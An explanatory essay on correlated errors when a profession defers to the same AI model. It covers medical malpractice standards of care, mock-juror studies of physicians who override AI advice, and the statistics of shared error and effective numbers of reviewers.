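# Correlated errors when a profession defers to the same AI model

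## What changes when a profession's errors come from one source

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now put many of their work questions to AI models, often the same few. If a model's answer to a question is wrong, everyone who relies on it for that question makes the same mistake. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors because they occur together more often than their separate rates would predict. They arise from what computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones. The problem is most serious in professions where the law judges each member largely by what other members do, because a popular model can then affect both the mistake and the standard for judging it.

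Suppose ten thousand doctors each see one patient with the same unusual combination of symptoms and test results. Each doctor judges the case alone and has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, whatever the others do. About 500 patients will then get a wrong diagnosis, and the number will almost always fall between 430 and 570.

Now suppose all ten thousand doctors follow one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong about this presentation. The expected number of wrong diagnoses is still 500, but the actual number will be zero if the model is right and 10,000 if it is wrong.

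A single patient faces the same risk in both situations. The difference matters to whoever has to deal with the total number of errors, such as a hospital, an insurer or a court. The 5% also means something different in each situation. With independent doctors it is a frequency that anyone could count, while with the shared model it reflects uncertainty about whether the model gets this presentation right, which a handful of test cases could settle.

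Real models are a little less uniform than this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the standard theoretical picture, in which institutions that use the same model have perfectly correlated errors. But language models answer with some randomness, so two runs on one question can differ. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions, where 0 would mean independence and 1 that the runs always fail together. The figure ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral one. Diagnosis differs from forecasting, but if clinical questions behave similarly, the outcome would be closer to "few or most" than to "none or 10,000".

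### The terms

The law is part of the reason ten thousand doctors might follow one model. Professionals are negligent if they fall below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of them. To determine that standard, courts look at custom, which is what members of the profession ordinarily do. Some courts treat custom as evidence of the standard and others as its definition. Either way, if most doctors in a field come to consult a model before they diagnose, a doctor who doesn't may have to justify that choice if a patient sues.

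Professionals defer to a model when they adopt its answer in place of their own judgment. A lawyer who reads the model's answer, looks up the statute and changes her mind has consulted the model without deferring to it, so any errors she makes are her own.

A base model is the general AI model on which a vendor builds a professional product. Products with different names may use the same base model, so the number of brands in use is a poor measure of how many separate sources of error a profession has.

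Errors are correlated when they coincide more often than their separate rates would predict, but that prediction depends on which cases are counted. Suppose two doctors have never met and use no software. Half of their cases are easy, and they get all of those right. The other half are hard, and each doctor misses 20% of them. Each therefore misses 10% overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss the same case 1% of the time. They both miss it 2% of the time, because the hard cases are hard for both of them. Among the hard cases alone, the correlation disappears. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on which models and questions are included. A reported correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows what it was compared with.

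### Same case and different cases

Two different things can go wrong when professionals share a model, and most of the practical consequences depend on which one does.

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan with the help of a model and misses a small tumour because the model marks the scan as clear. The patient, still worried, asks a second radiologist, who happens to use the same model. If each radiologist had an independent 5% chance of missing the tumour, both would miss it in 1 of 400 such scans. If both simply adopt the model's answer, and the model misses 5% of such tumours, both miss it in 1 of 20. This is same-case correlation, the tendency of two reviewers of one case to be wrong together. When both radiologists simply adopt the model's answer, the patient learns nothing from the second opinion.

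Suppose several hundred law firms use the same model to find out how long a client has to sue over a certain kind of injury. The model's answer is three years, but the statute allows two. Every firm has a different client and no lawyer looks at another's file, yet hundreds of claims are filed too late. This is cross-case correlation, in which many professionals tend to be wrong together on different cases of one type, so a mistake that would have been one lawyer's is repeated across the profession.

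Each can occur without the other. If two doctors on one ward trust the same mistaken referral letter, they have a same-case problem that goes no further than the ward. The reverse happened in British general practice, well before language models. QRISK2 is a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Doctors use the score when deciding, for example, whether to prescribe statins. In April 2016 TPP, the supplier of the patient-record system SystmOne, found a fault in how the system transferred entries from the record to its built-in version of the calculator. According to an incident notice published by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, scores in practices using the system might have been wrong since 2009. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports the vendor's estimate that 260,000 to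 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

That is cross-case correlation on a national scale, even though a good second check was available throughout. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand got an unaffected score, as did anyone who used the online version. The fault could easily have gone unnoticed. If the affected patients were spread evenly over those seven years, a practice would have seen little more than one a month, and the scores were too high for some and too low for others. The British medicines and devices regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low, and the vendor fixed the fault centrally once it knew. The episode is therefore decent evidence of how far a shared error can spread and how long it can last, but weak evidence of how much harm it does.

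### Random error, systematic error and the average

A random error has no consistent connection to the features of a case. A tired doctor might misread a blood result on Tuesday and read an identical one correctly on Wednesday. A systematic error follows from some feature of the case and recurs whenever that feature does. For example, a model trained on too few patients of some kind may be wrong for nearly all such patients. The all-or-nothing outcome for the ten thousand patients comes from a shared systematic error, because random errors scatter across cases even when everyone uses the same tool.

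The usual accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model's errors are scattered at random or concentrated in certain kinds of case. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of case, and two models each score 95% on a test covering them. Model A is wrong on a random 5% of cases of every kind, while Model B is always right on 95 kinds and always wrong on the other five. A second run of Model A will usually catch a mistake, but a second run of Model B will repeat it, and every doctor who defers to Model B will be wrong about every patient whose case is one of those five kinds. Telling the models apart requires breaking down the results by kind of case, which is hardest for the kinds too rare to appear often in a test.

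Separate models can make the same errors even when they are highly accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work on "model multiplicity", the finding that many equally accurate models can exist for one task and still give conflicting predictions about particular people. A profession using several such models would have some protection from shared errors, but measurements on language models suggest less protection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more, even after the researchers accounted for a shared developer.

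Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and careful people would presumably choose them too. But as models become more accurate, their remaining mistakes become more alike, which weakens the hope that better models will err more independently.

### How the errors could pile up, and why a profession might accept them

A whole profession could come to repeat one AI model's errors. If a tool works well, enough practitioners may adopt it that using it becomes custom. Custom feeds into the standard of care, so working without the tool becomes a legal risk, and practitioners converge on it or on rival products with the same base model. They may then start to defer to the model, especially if Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) were right to argue, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, that a doctor who overrides a statistically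 better machine takes on a serious malpractice risk. As practitioners defer, the model's systematic errors enter thousands of files. Second opinions and peer review stop catching them, because the reviewers use the same model or have come to see its answer as normal. When someone does notice the errors, many claims are then brought at once.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Lawyers dispute the first step. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a duty to adopt or rely on AI arises only where institutions have endorsed it and doctors have enough information about the system to make their own judgment. Adoption is much better documented. The American Medical Association's annual survey found that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023 (*AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*, 2026). Their most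 common uses, though, are summarizing research and writing clinical notes.

A JAMA study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions, shows convergence on one product more clearly. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that active users in the study rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The company supplied the data, and three of the co-authors work for it. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, where a surgeon is presumably least able to recognize a wrong answer. None of these numbers measures deference, because a doctor who consults a model often may still reach her own conclusions.

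There is also a good case for accepting the shared errors. Suppose the model's chance of being wrong about the unusual presentation is 2% rather than 5%. Expected wrong diagnoses fall from 500 to 200, and each of the ten thousand patients has a better chance of a correct diagnosis by following the model. Anyone who still prefers scattered errors would have to justify giving up 300 correct diagnoses on average. Such an advantage in accuracy is plausible. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, says that randomized trials have validated more accurate AI interpretation of medical images. In an August 2026 JAMA essay quoted by Medical Economics, the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two coauthors went further. They argued that where AI alone consistently beats doctors alone, keeping a human in the loop to correct it "is likely to worsen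 rather than improve AI performance."

The AMA rejects that. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The physician Adam Rodman offered a more useful caution, telling Narang (2026) that a model's good diagnostic performance on real clinical data does not mean that deploying it makes a difference to patients.

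Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, challenge the comparison with independent human judgment. Doctors, like other people, share training, culture and biases, so their errors correlate too. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Faults may also be easier to find and remove when all the outcomes come from a single algorithm. Their analysis is mostly about hiring, where the fixed number of jobs limits the damage, because if every firm wrongly rejects one candidate, someone else gets the job. They leave medicine to future work because its structure differs. That difference matters here because there is no limit on how many patients can receive the same wrong diagnosis.

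The point about finding faults is probably the strongest argument for the shared model, but it is hard to see in the example of the ten thousand doctors, where all the patients arrive at once. In practice they arrive one after another. If somebody spots the model's error after the first 1,000 patients and the vendor corrects it, the expected number of wrong diagnoses drops from 500 to 50, even though the model's initial accuracy is the same. No single correction could fix ten thousand doctors' unrelated mistakes. But the QRISK2 fault was also easy to correct centrally, and nobody found it for about seven years. Whether a shared model is safer than many fallible doctors therefore depends a good deal on how soon someone notices its errors, and the people best placed to notice are those who have not already adopted its answer.

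## How a standard of care based on custom spreads one tool

The legal risk of disagreeing with a model partly determines how many professionals keep checking it against their own judgment. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that the lapse caused the injury. Jurors can't usually tell what a competent radiologist would have seen on a scan, so each side calls an expert witness, typically another radiologist, to describe what members of the field do or would accept. Through this testimony, a popular tool can become part of the standard of care without any legislature or regulator requiring it.

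### Custom as evidence and custom as the rule

In most negligence cases, American courts treat custom only as evidence of reasonable care. In the leading case, the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* sailed the Atlantic coast in 1928 without a working radio, so its crew couldn't hear the storm warnings. Coastal operators had no general custom of carrying radios. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that this was no excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A suitable radio was cheap, some operators already had one, and courts had the final say on what care required.

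Doctors enjoyed a more generous rule for most of the twentieth century. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes how their customary practices came to define the standard of care. Judges and scholars justified this mainly by arguing that lay jurors shouldn't condemn what skilled practitioners widely do, and that doctors could be trusted to put patients before profit. Some courts still apply the rule strictly. In a 2017 Wisconsin case that Peters cites, the customary standard "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective." The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "restatements" of the law influence state courts, has described a similar approach for lawyers and for professions generally.

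Many states have since moved away from custom. By 2000, roughly 40% used the language of reasonable care, which asks what a reasonable physician would have done, and Peters now estimates that nearly half have abandoned the custom rule. Even in the other states, judges often let experts testify that care was "acceptable" without asking how common it was. Few experts would know, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that proving a custom would take a national survey. So "custom" in a courtroom often means an expert's impression of what colleagues do, and an expert could easily think everyone uses a tool when that isn't true.

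English courts start from *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. *The conundrums of the reasonable patient standard in English medical law* explains that under *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if one responsible group of doctors accepted their practice at the time, even if others might reasonably have acted differently. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. The defendants won both cases, but Berz cites *Marriott* (1999) as a sign that judges will sometimes reject a professional view. In that case, a small risk of serious harm was enough to make the failure to refer a patient for available diagnostic technology logically indefensible.

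The restatement of medical malpractice law that the American Law Institute finished in 2024 defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances (quoted in Nikolic, 2026, *Regarded as Competent*). Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a common practice that doctors themselves consider deficient no longer protects them. The state of medical knowledge also counts, but Nikolic complains that the drafters never explain what happens when the evidence contradicts a practice that doctors still accept. State courts don't have to follow the restatement, and New York's highest court has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis.

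These differences affect when any legal pressure to adopt AI begins. Froomkin and colleagues expect states with a reasonable-care rule to press doctors to adopt a better diagnostic system as soon as the evidence for it is clear. Where custom is a defence, the pressure comes later, once the system is in common use, but is then strong for doctors who have yet to adopt it. *Bolam* gives doctors more choice, since users and non-users can each cite a responsible body of opinion for as long as both bodies exist.

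### From early adoption to expected use

At first, few doctors use the tool. If one of them follows its advice instead of giving the ordinary treatment and the patient suffers, an expert can testify that most colleagues would have done something else. As more doctors adopt the tool, the field divides, and doctors in both groups can point to respected colleagues who practice as they do. Eventually most doctors use it, and those who don't have to explain why.

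Nikolic describes an illustration in the restatement that shows the last step. A surgeon uses an old tourniquet technique that, according to the patient's expert, damages nerves. The surgeon is not in breach while a respectable minority of competent colleagues still uses it, but the result changes once experts testify that the profession no longer accepts the technique. If diagnosis without AI followed the same course, a doctor who had worked the same way for twenty years could become negligent because her colleagues had changed how they work.

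A new tool can become the standard of care quickly. Froomkin and colleagues recount that in 1910 a Washington court heard testimony that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and refused to treat the failure to take one as decisive. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make out a case of negligence. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders about ten years after the first clinical articles on them, following an endorsement by an American Heart Association working group in 1988.

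Courts have occasionally required a precaution before the profession did. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found an eye doctor negligent for not giving a younger patient a cheap glaucoma test, even though the profession's standard didn't require it. Courts elsewhere did not follow that decision directly, and the new restatement includes an illustration with similar facts in which the patient loses. AI is therefore more likely to enter the standard of care through expert opinion and official guidance than through a court ruling that comes before both.

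Once a tool is part of the standard of care, it may stay in use even after new evidence weakens the case for it. Electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, is a worrying precedent for shared errors. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts over monitoring continued, and American hospitals use it in about 85% of births.

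It is less clear how strongly doctors respond to the legal standard. Froomkin and colleagues cite research finding that when states replaced custom-based standards with a national standard of reasonable care, the rate at which their doctors adopted innovations moved towards the national average. That suggests the legal test influences practice and can make it more uniform. But Peters cites evidence that nearly half of physicians don't follow clinical guidelines. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Liability evidently leaves a lot of variation in place, at least where changing takes effort. Adopting an AI model takes much less effort than adopting most medical innovations, because a hospital can send it data over a network without installing a machine or training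 a surgeon.

### Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's argument

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* assumes that a machine-learning system will one day make significantly fewer errors of one kind than human doctors do in some diagnostic specialty, and no more of the other kind. It has in mind specialties like radiology, where another doctor sees the patient and uses the specialist's report.

On this argument, once the system is demonstrably better, courts will treat its use as the standard of care, and a doctor or hospital without it will risk losing any case in which the patient got a wrong diagnosis. Insurers and hospitals will then insist on it. A doctor working with the system could still be part of the standard if the two together did better than the system alone. If the system later did as well by itself, using it alone would meet the standard.

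Hospitals will be paying for both the machine and the doctors, so they will want to employ fewer doctors and have each one review more of the machine's diagnoses. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that a doctor with so many cases would catch subtle errors. She would probably still be liable for them, and they call a doctor in this position a "crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

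The larger worry in the article is the effect on medical knowledge. If the system consistently misreads certain symptoms and doctors act on its diagnosis, developers will train the next version on records that contain the results of that mistake and few examples of anyone trying something else. Neither the system nor an outside observer could necessarily tell that a better diagnosis existed. Fewer doctors would also train as specialists, so fewer people could label new data or audit the system.

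Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies, including competing AI systems, a tax on machine learning and exceptions to malpractice law. They settle on changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a human doctor, and accept that this would be expensive.

The argument is conditional, and its first condition is hard to meet. Berz cites a 2025 study in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, so good average performance on test data doesn't establish that a model is superior on a ward. Froomkin and colleagues also concede that cost could push hospitals in the same direction even without malpractice law, so liability reform might only slow the process.

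According to the article, a doctor takes a "terrible malpractice risk" if she overrides a statistically superior machine, but she also has a duty to step in if she believes its diagnosis is wrong. She could face both the risk and the duty with the same patient. She won't know which applies until the outcome is clear, and by then jurors will also know the outcome.

### Who risks liability when doctor and model disagree

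A doctor can follow or reject a model's advice, and that advice can be right or wrong. The table applies the rules above to those four cases. It assumes that the doctor has already consulted the model and that her own alternative was ordinary treatment.

| Case | Before the tool is customary | After the tool is customary |
|---|---|---|
| Follows, model right | Claim unlikely, since no error harmed the patient | Claim unlikely |
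| Follows, model wrong | Doctor exposed if the advice departed from usual practice; much safer if it matched | Doctor has a strong defence unless the error was obvious or the case lay outside the tool's intended use; the patient may pursue the supplier |
| Rejects, model right | Doctor can defend her choice as usual practice, but the model's correct advice is now evidence against her | Doctor most exposed; she needs a reason specific to the patient or a known limitation of the tool |
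| Rejects, model wrong | Claim unlikely | Claim unlikely |

Only the two middle rows matter much, because a negligence claim requires an injury that better care would have avoided. As the tool becomes customary, the greater legal risk shifts from following it when it is wrong to rejecting it when it is right. Doctors and hospitals can then also be liable for never consulting the tool if it would have caught the problem.

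Some invented numbers show how far this could distort a decision. Suppose the tool is customary and a doctor disagrees with its answer. She has a 10% chance of losing a claim if she follows the tool and it is wrong, and a 40% chance if she overrides it and it was right. The injury is equally bad either way. If she thinks the probability that the tool is wrong about this patient is p, her expected liability is 0.1p if she follows it and 0.4(1 − p) if she overrides it. The two are equal when p is 0.8.

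A doctor who thought only of liability would therefore follow the model unless she was more than 80% sure it was wrong. Her patient would want her to override it whenever she was more than 50% sure. Between those figures, she has probably spotted an error but has a legal reason to repeat it. If the two chances were swapped, as they might be before the tool becomes customary, the same doctor would follow the model only if she was at least 80% sure it was right. Doctors also care about their patients, so real thresholds should be less extreme, but liability still pushes everyone who uses the tool in the same direction.

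### Why colleagues' tool is the safer choice

The same reasoning applies to choosing between tools. Suppose most of a doctor's colleagues use model A, which misses 50 of every 1,000 cases of some disease, and hardly anyone uses model B, which misses 40. If she uses A and it misses a case, her expert witness can tell the jury that most of the field relies on the same product, whereas if she uses B, the patient's lawyer will ask why she picked something so unusual. If claims succeed 10% of the time after A's errors and 30% of the time after B's, A leads to 5 successful claims per 1,000 cases and B to 12. B is better for her patients, but it would have to miss fewer than 17 cases per 1,000 to be the safer choice for her.

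Those success rates are invented, but university physicians have often complained to Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with scientifically discredited practices than to depart from them.

The strength of this effect depends on the legal rule, and it should be greatest where custom is conclusive. *Bolam* protects a doctor whose choice has the support of one responsible group, and under the restatement an innovation that peers consider reasonable doesn't expose its user to liability merely because it is unusual. Model B would be much easier to defend once a few hundred respected specialists had adopted it. The law therefore encourages the use of *some* accepted model more strongly than the use of any particular one. Convergence on one underlying model also requires that price, marketing or official approval favour a single product, or that several accepted products share a base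 model.

Nikolic recounts the legal scholar James Henderson's argument that defensive medicine and custom-based standards form a "feedback loop" in which doctors adopt a practice to avoid lawsuits, the practice becomes customary, and the higher standard encourages more defensive medicine. In the same way, some doctors might adopt an AI model mainly because others had, and an expert would later count them among its users.

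### What mock jurors do

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of whether ordinary people punish doctors for disagreeing with AI. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. They analysed 1,356 people's answers after excluding the rest, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each person read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system that the hospital routinely used. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

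In 2023 and 2024, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included the physicians because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide a case. Higher scores mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

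| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023–24 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

In every group, the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose scored worst. But she had gone against both the AI and ordinary practice, so the result can't separate the two effects. The nonstandard rows are more useful, because there the doctor had to choose between the AI's advice and custom. In 2020, Americans slightly preferred the doctor who followed the AI's advice, even though she gave five times the usual dose and this harmed the patient. In the later samples the difference was not statistically significant.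 Following ordinary practice, traditionally a doctor's best defence, gave her no clear advantage once the AI had advised against it.

Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked whether *most* physicians would have made the decision. Participants seemed to treat the machine's advice as a clue to what doctors normally do. If real jurors think like that, a model could affect what they think is customary before it changes what doctors do.

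The authors predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. So far, the American figures don't support this. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in the later study. The samples and question wording differed, so the fall may not reflect a change in attitudes, but it is not evidence that the incentive is growing.

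Radiology is a simpler case because the model either flags an abnormality or doesn't. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports a May 2025 NEJM AI study by Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues. Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

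When the radiologist and the AI both missed a brain bleed, participants sided with the patient half the time. That fell to a third when they learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Information about error rates also made participants less likely to side with the patient when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist. Telling jurors that a model is fallible therefore helps doctors who share its mistake as well as those who override it.

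A follow-up study with 282 participants varied the radiologist's routine. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist missed it and the patient suffered irreversible damage. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read than after a single read. Jurors seem to give some credit for visible effort, so the AI penalty may depend partly on how a hospital organizes the work.

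All of these are judgments by individuals reading short scenarios. Real jurors deliberate after hearing experts from both sides, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The scenarios also start with a doctor who has already consulted an AI, so they are evidence about the penalty for disagreeing with a model, but not about the penalty for never consulting one.

### A duty to use AI and a duty to obey it

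Courts could require doctors to consult an AI model without requiring them to defer to it, and those doctors could still catch its mistakes.

Neither duty generally exists at present. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, holds that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. Widespread use of AI for paperwork, such as drafting notes, doesn't make it customary to diagnose with AI. The review also relays a report that the body handling negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims that name AI use as a possible factor. Those claims concern care that involved AI, so they don't test whether doctors must use it.

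Berz would make it hard to establish either a duty to use a tool or a duty to follow its recommendations. She requires regulatory approval, institutional endorsement and adequate information for doctors before there is any duty to use a tool. In England the endorsement could come from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service. A duty to follow a particular recommendation also requires that it suit the patient and that the doctor be able to understand in clinical terms why the system made it. Average accuracy is not enough, because a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor treating the patient, and may still give worse results for patients with rare conditions or from minorities underrepresented in the data.

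This is a good answer to the claim that statistical superiority alone will force doctors to defer, but it is less reassuring about uniformity. Berz accepts that professional custom may eventually replace formal endorsement, and that doctors would then have to justify departing from the system's outputs. She would also expect a doctor who declines an endorsed and sufficiently transparent tool to give a better reason than "mere unease". Endorsement by one national body could bring a whole health service to the same product faster than custom would. That product might well be better than what doctors would have chosen separately, but any flaw the evaluators missed would affect the whole service at once.

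Her framework also leaves out generative models such as GPT and focuses on systems that analyse scans and clinical data. For those systems, software can highlight the part of an image that influenced the result. A chatbot can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer, so it is hard to know whether a chatbot would ever meet her interpretability condition.

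American law may keep the two duties further apart. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* quotes a provision of the restatement under which following an authoritative guideline can rebut a claim of negligence, or even be sufficient to show acceptable care. Nikolic notes that departing from a guideline, however, cannot by itself establish a breach. If a medical society recommended an AI model in such a guideline, doctors who followed the recommendation would gain a defense against negligence claims, and those who didn't could still defend their choice. Cautious doctors would therefore have a reason to follow the recommendation, even without a duty to do so.

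In practice, a duty to use AI could also become close to a duty to obey it. Once a doctor has to consult a model, its answer is in the patient's file, and if she was wrong to reject it, the patient's lawyer can show it to the jury. The radiology experiments suggest that jurors will hold the rejection against her. *Augmentation or erosion?* endorses the advice that doctors record why they accept or reject a recommendation, and that they give a reason beyond the system having produced it. Doctors who override a model would then have a better defence, and doctors who accept its answer would have to explain why, which custom alone would not require.

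## The arithmetic of shared error

The legal pressure to use a common tool is worrying only if shared errors do more damage than scattered ones. The example of the ten thousand doctors showed only the extremes of full independence and universal copying. Most professions will fall between these, and a short formula covers the whole range.

### How correlation widens the range of outcomes

Let *n* be the number of doctors, each with one patient, and *p* each doctor's chance of making a wrong diagnosis. Each doctor scores 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The average score is *p*, and the variance, a measure of spread, is *p*(1 − *p*). Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two doctors' scores, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The covariance of two scores, which measures how much they vary together, is then *ρp*(1 − *p*).

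The total number of errors is the sum of the scores. Its average is *np*, or 500 in the example, whatever the correlation. Its variance is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of doctors:

variance of total errors = *n·p*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)·*ρ·p*(1 − *p*) = *n·p*(1 − *p*)·[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With 10,000 doctors and a 5% error rate, the part of the variance formula before the square bracket is 475. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of errors typically falls from its average of 500.

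| Correlation *ρ* | Standard deviation of total errors | Chance that a doctor is wrong, given that another one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 219 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 690 | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,541 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2,179 | 100% |

Even a very weak correlation matters, because the formula multiplies it by the number of other doctors. At a correlation of 0.01, one doctor's mistake raises the chance of another's from 5% to about 6%. Nobody would spot that by comparing two doctors' records, but the total number of mistakes is ten times as variable as it would be if they were independent.

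Making the profession larger doesn't eliminate the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for the share of a group that is right, and shows that the variance of this share never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of patients with a wrong diagnosis has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, whether there are ten thousand doctors or a million.

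The standard deviation doesn't show how large the worst error totals can be. Suppose all ten thousand doctors in a profession see each of many different unusual presentations. In one profession, the doctors judge independently for 90% of presentations and all copy a single source for the other 10%. They usually make about 500 errors, but for one presentation in 200 they make 10,000. In another profession, nobody copies anybody, but 5% of presentations are deceptive enough to fool 35% of doctors, while the rest fool about 3.4%. These doctors make around 340 errors for most presentations and 3,500 for one in 20. Both professions have an average of 500 errors and a correlation of 0.1, but an insurer that could survive 3,500 claims and not 10,000 would care a lot about which one it was covering.

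### What a group of reviewers is worth

The ten thousand doctors had different patients, so *ρ* measured cross-case correlation. The same algebra applies when several reviewers look at one patient, with *ρ* now measuring same-case correlation. The share of *n* correlated reviewers who are wrong has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. For *m* independent reviewers it is just *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent judgments:

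effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

By this measure, two doctors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent doctors, and ten count as 1.8. As the group grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 a group of any size counts as fewer than two independent doctors.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for that number to nine language models from seven developers. On a test of textual reasoning, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and five of them to 1.96.

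The ceiling of 1/*ρ* holds when every pair of reviewers is about equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating it as a general limit. A hospital whose reviewers all use one model could gain more by adding one doctor who works without it than by adding twenty who use it.

### Condorcet's theorem and the three reviewers

The usual argument for asking several people goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each member of a group is more likely than not to get it right. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority vote is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

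If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong when two or all three of them err. With independent errors, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

Now suppose all three copy one judgment in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest. The majority is wrong in half of 10% plus half of 2.8%, which is 6.4%, so copying half the time removes half of the benefit of having three reviewers. Nine independent reviewers would produce a wrong majority less than 0.1% of the time, but if they too all copy one judgment in half of the cases, the figure is just over 5%. It can't fall below 5% however many more reviewers the hospital adds. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that when language models' errors share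 a common factor, the error rate of a majority vote has a nonzero minimum that adding models can't remove.

In the half-copying example, any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, but that alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. With the same 10% error rate and the same correlation between every pair, the majority could be wrong anywhere from 5.5% to 14.5% of the time. The rate reaches 14.5% only if, when anyone errs, nearly always exactly two reviewers are wrong together and outvote the one who is right. That pattern is unlikely in practice, but it shows that a vote among correlated reviewers can be less accurate than a single reviewer.

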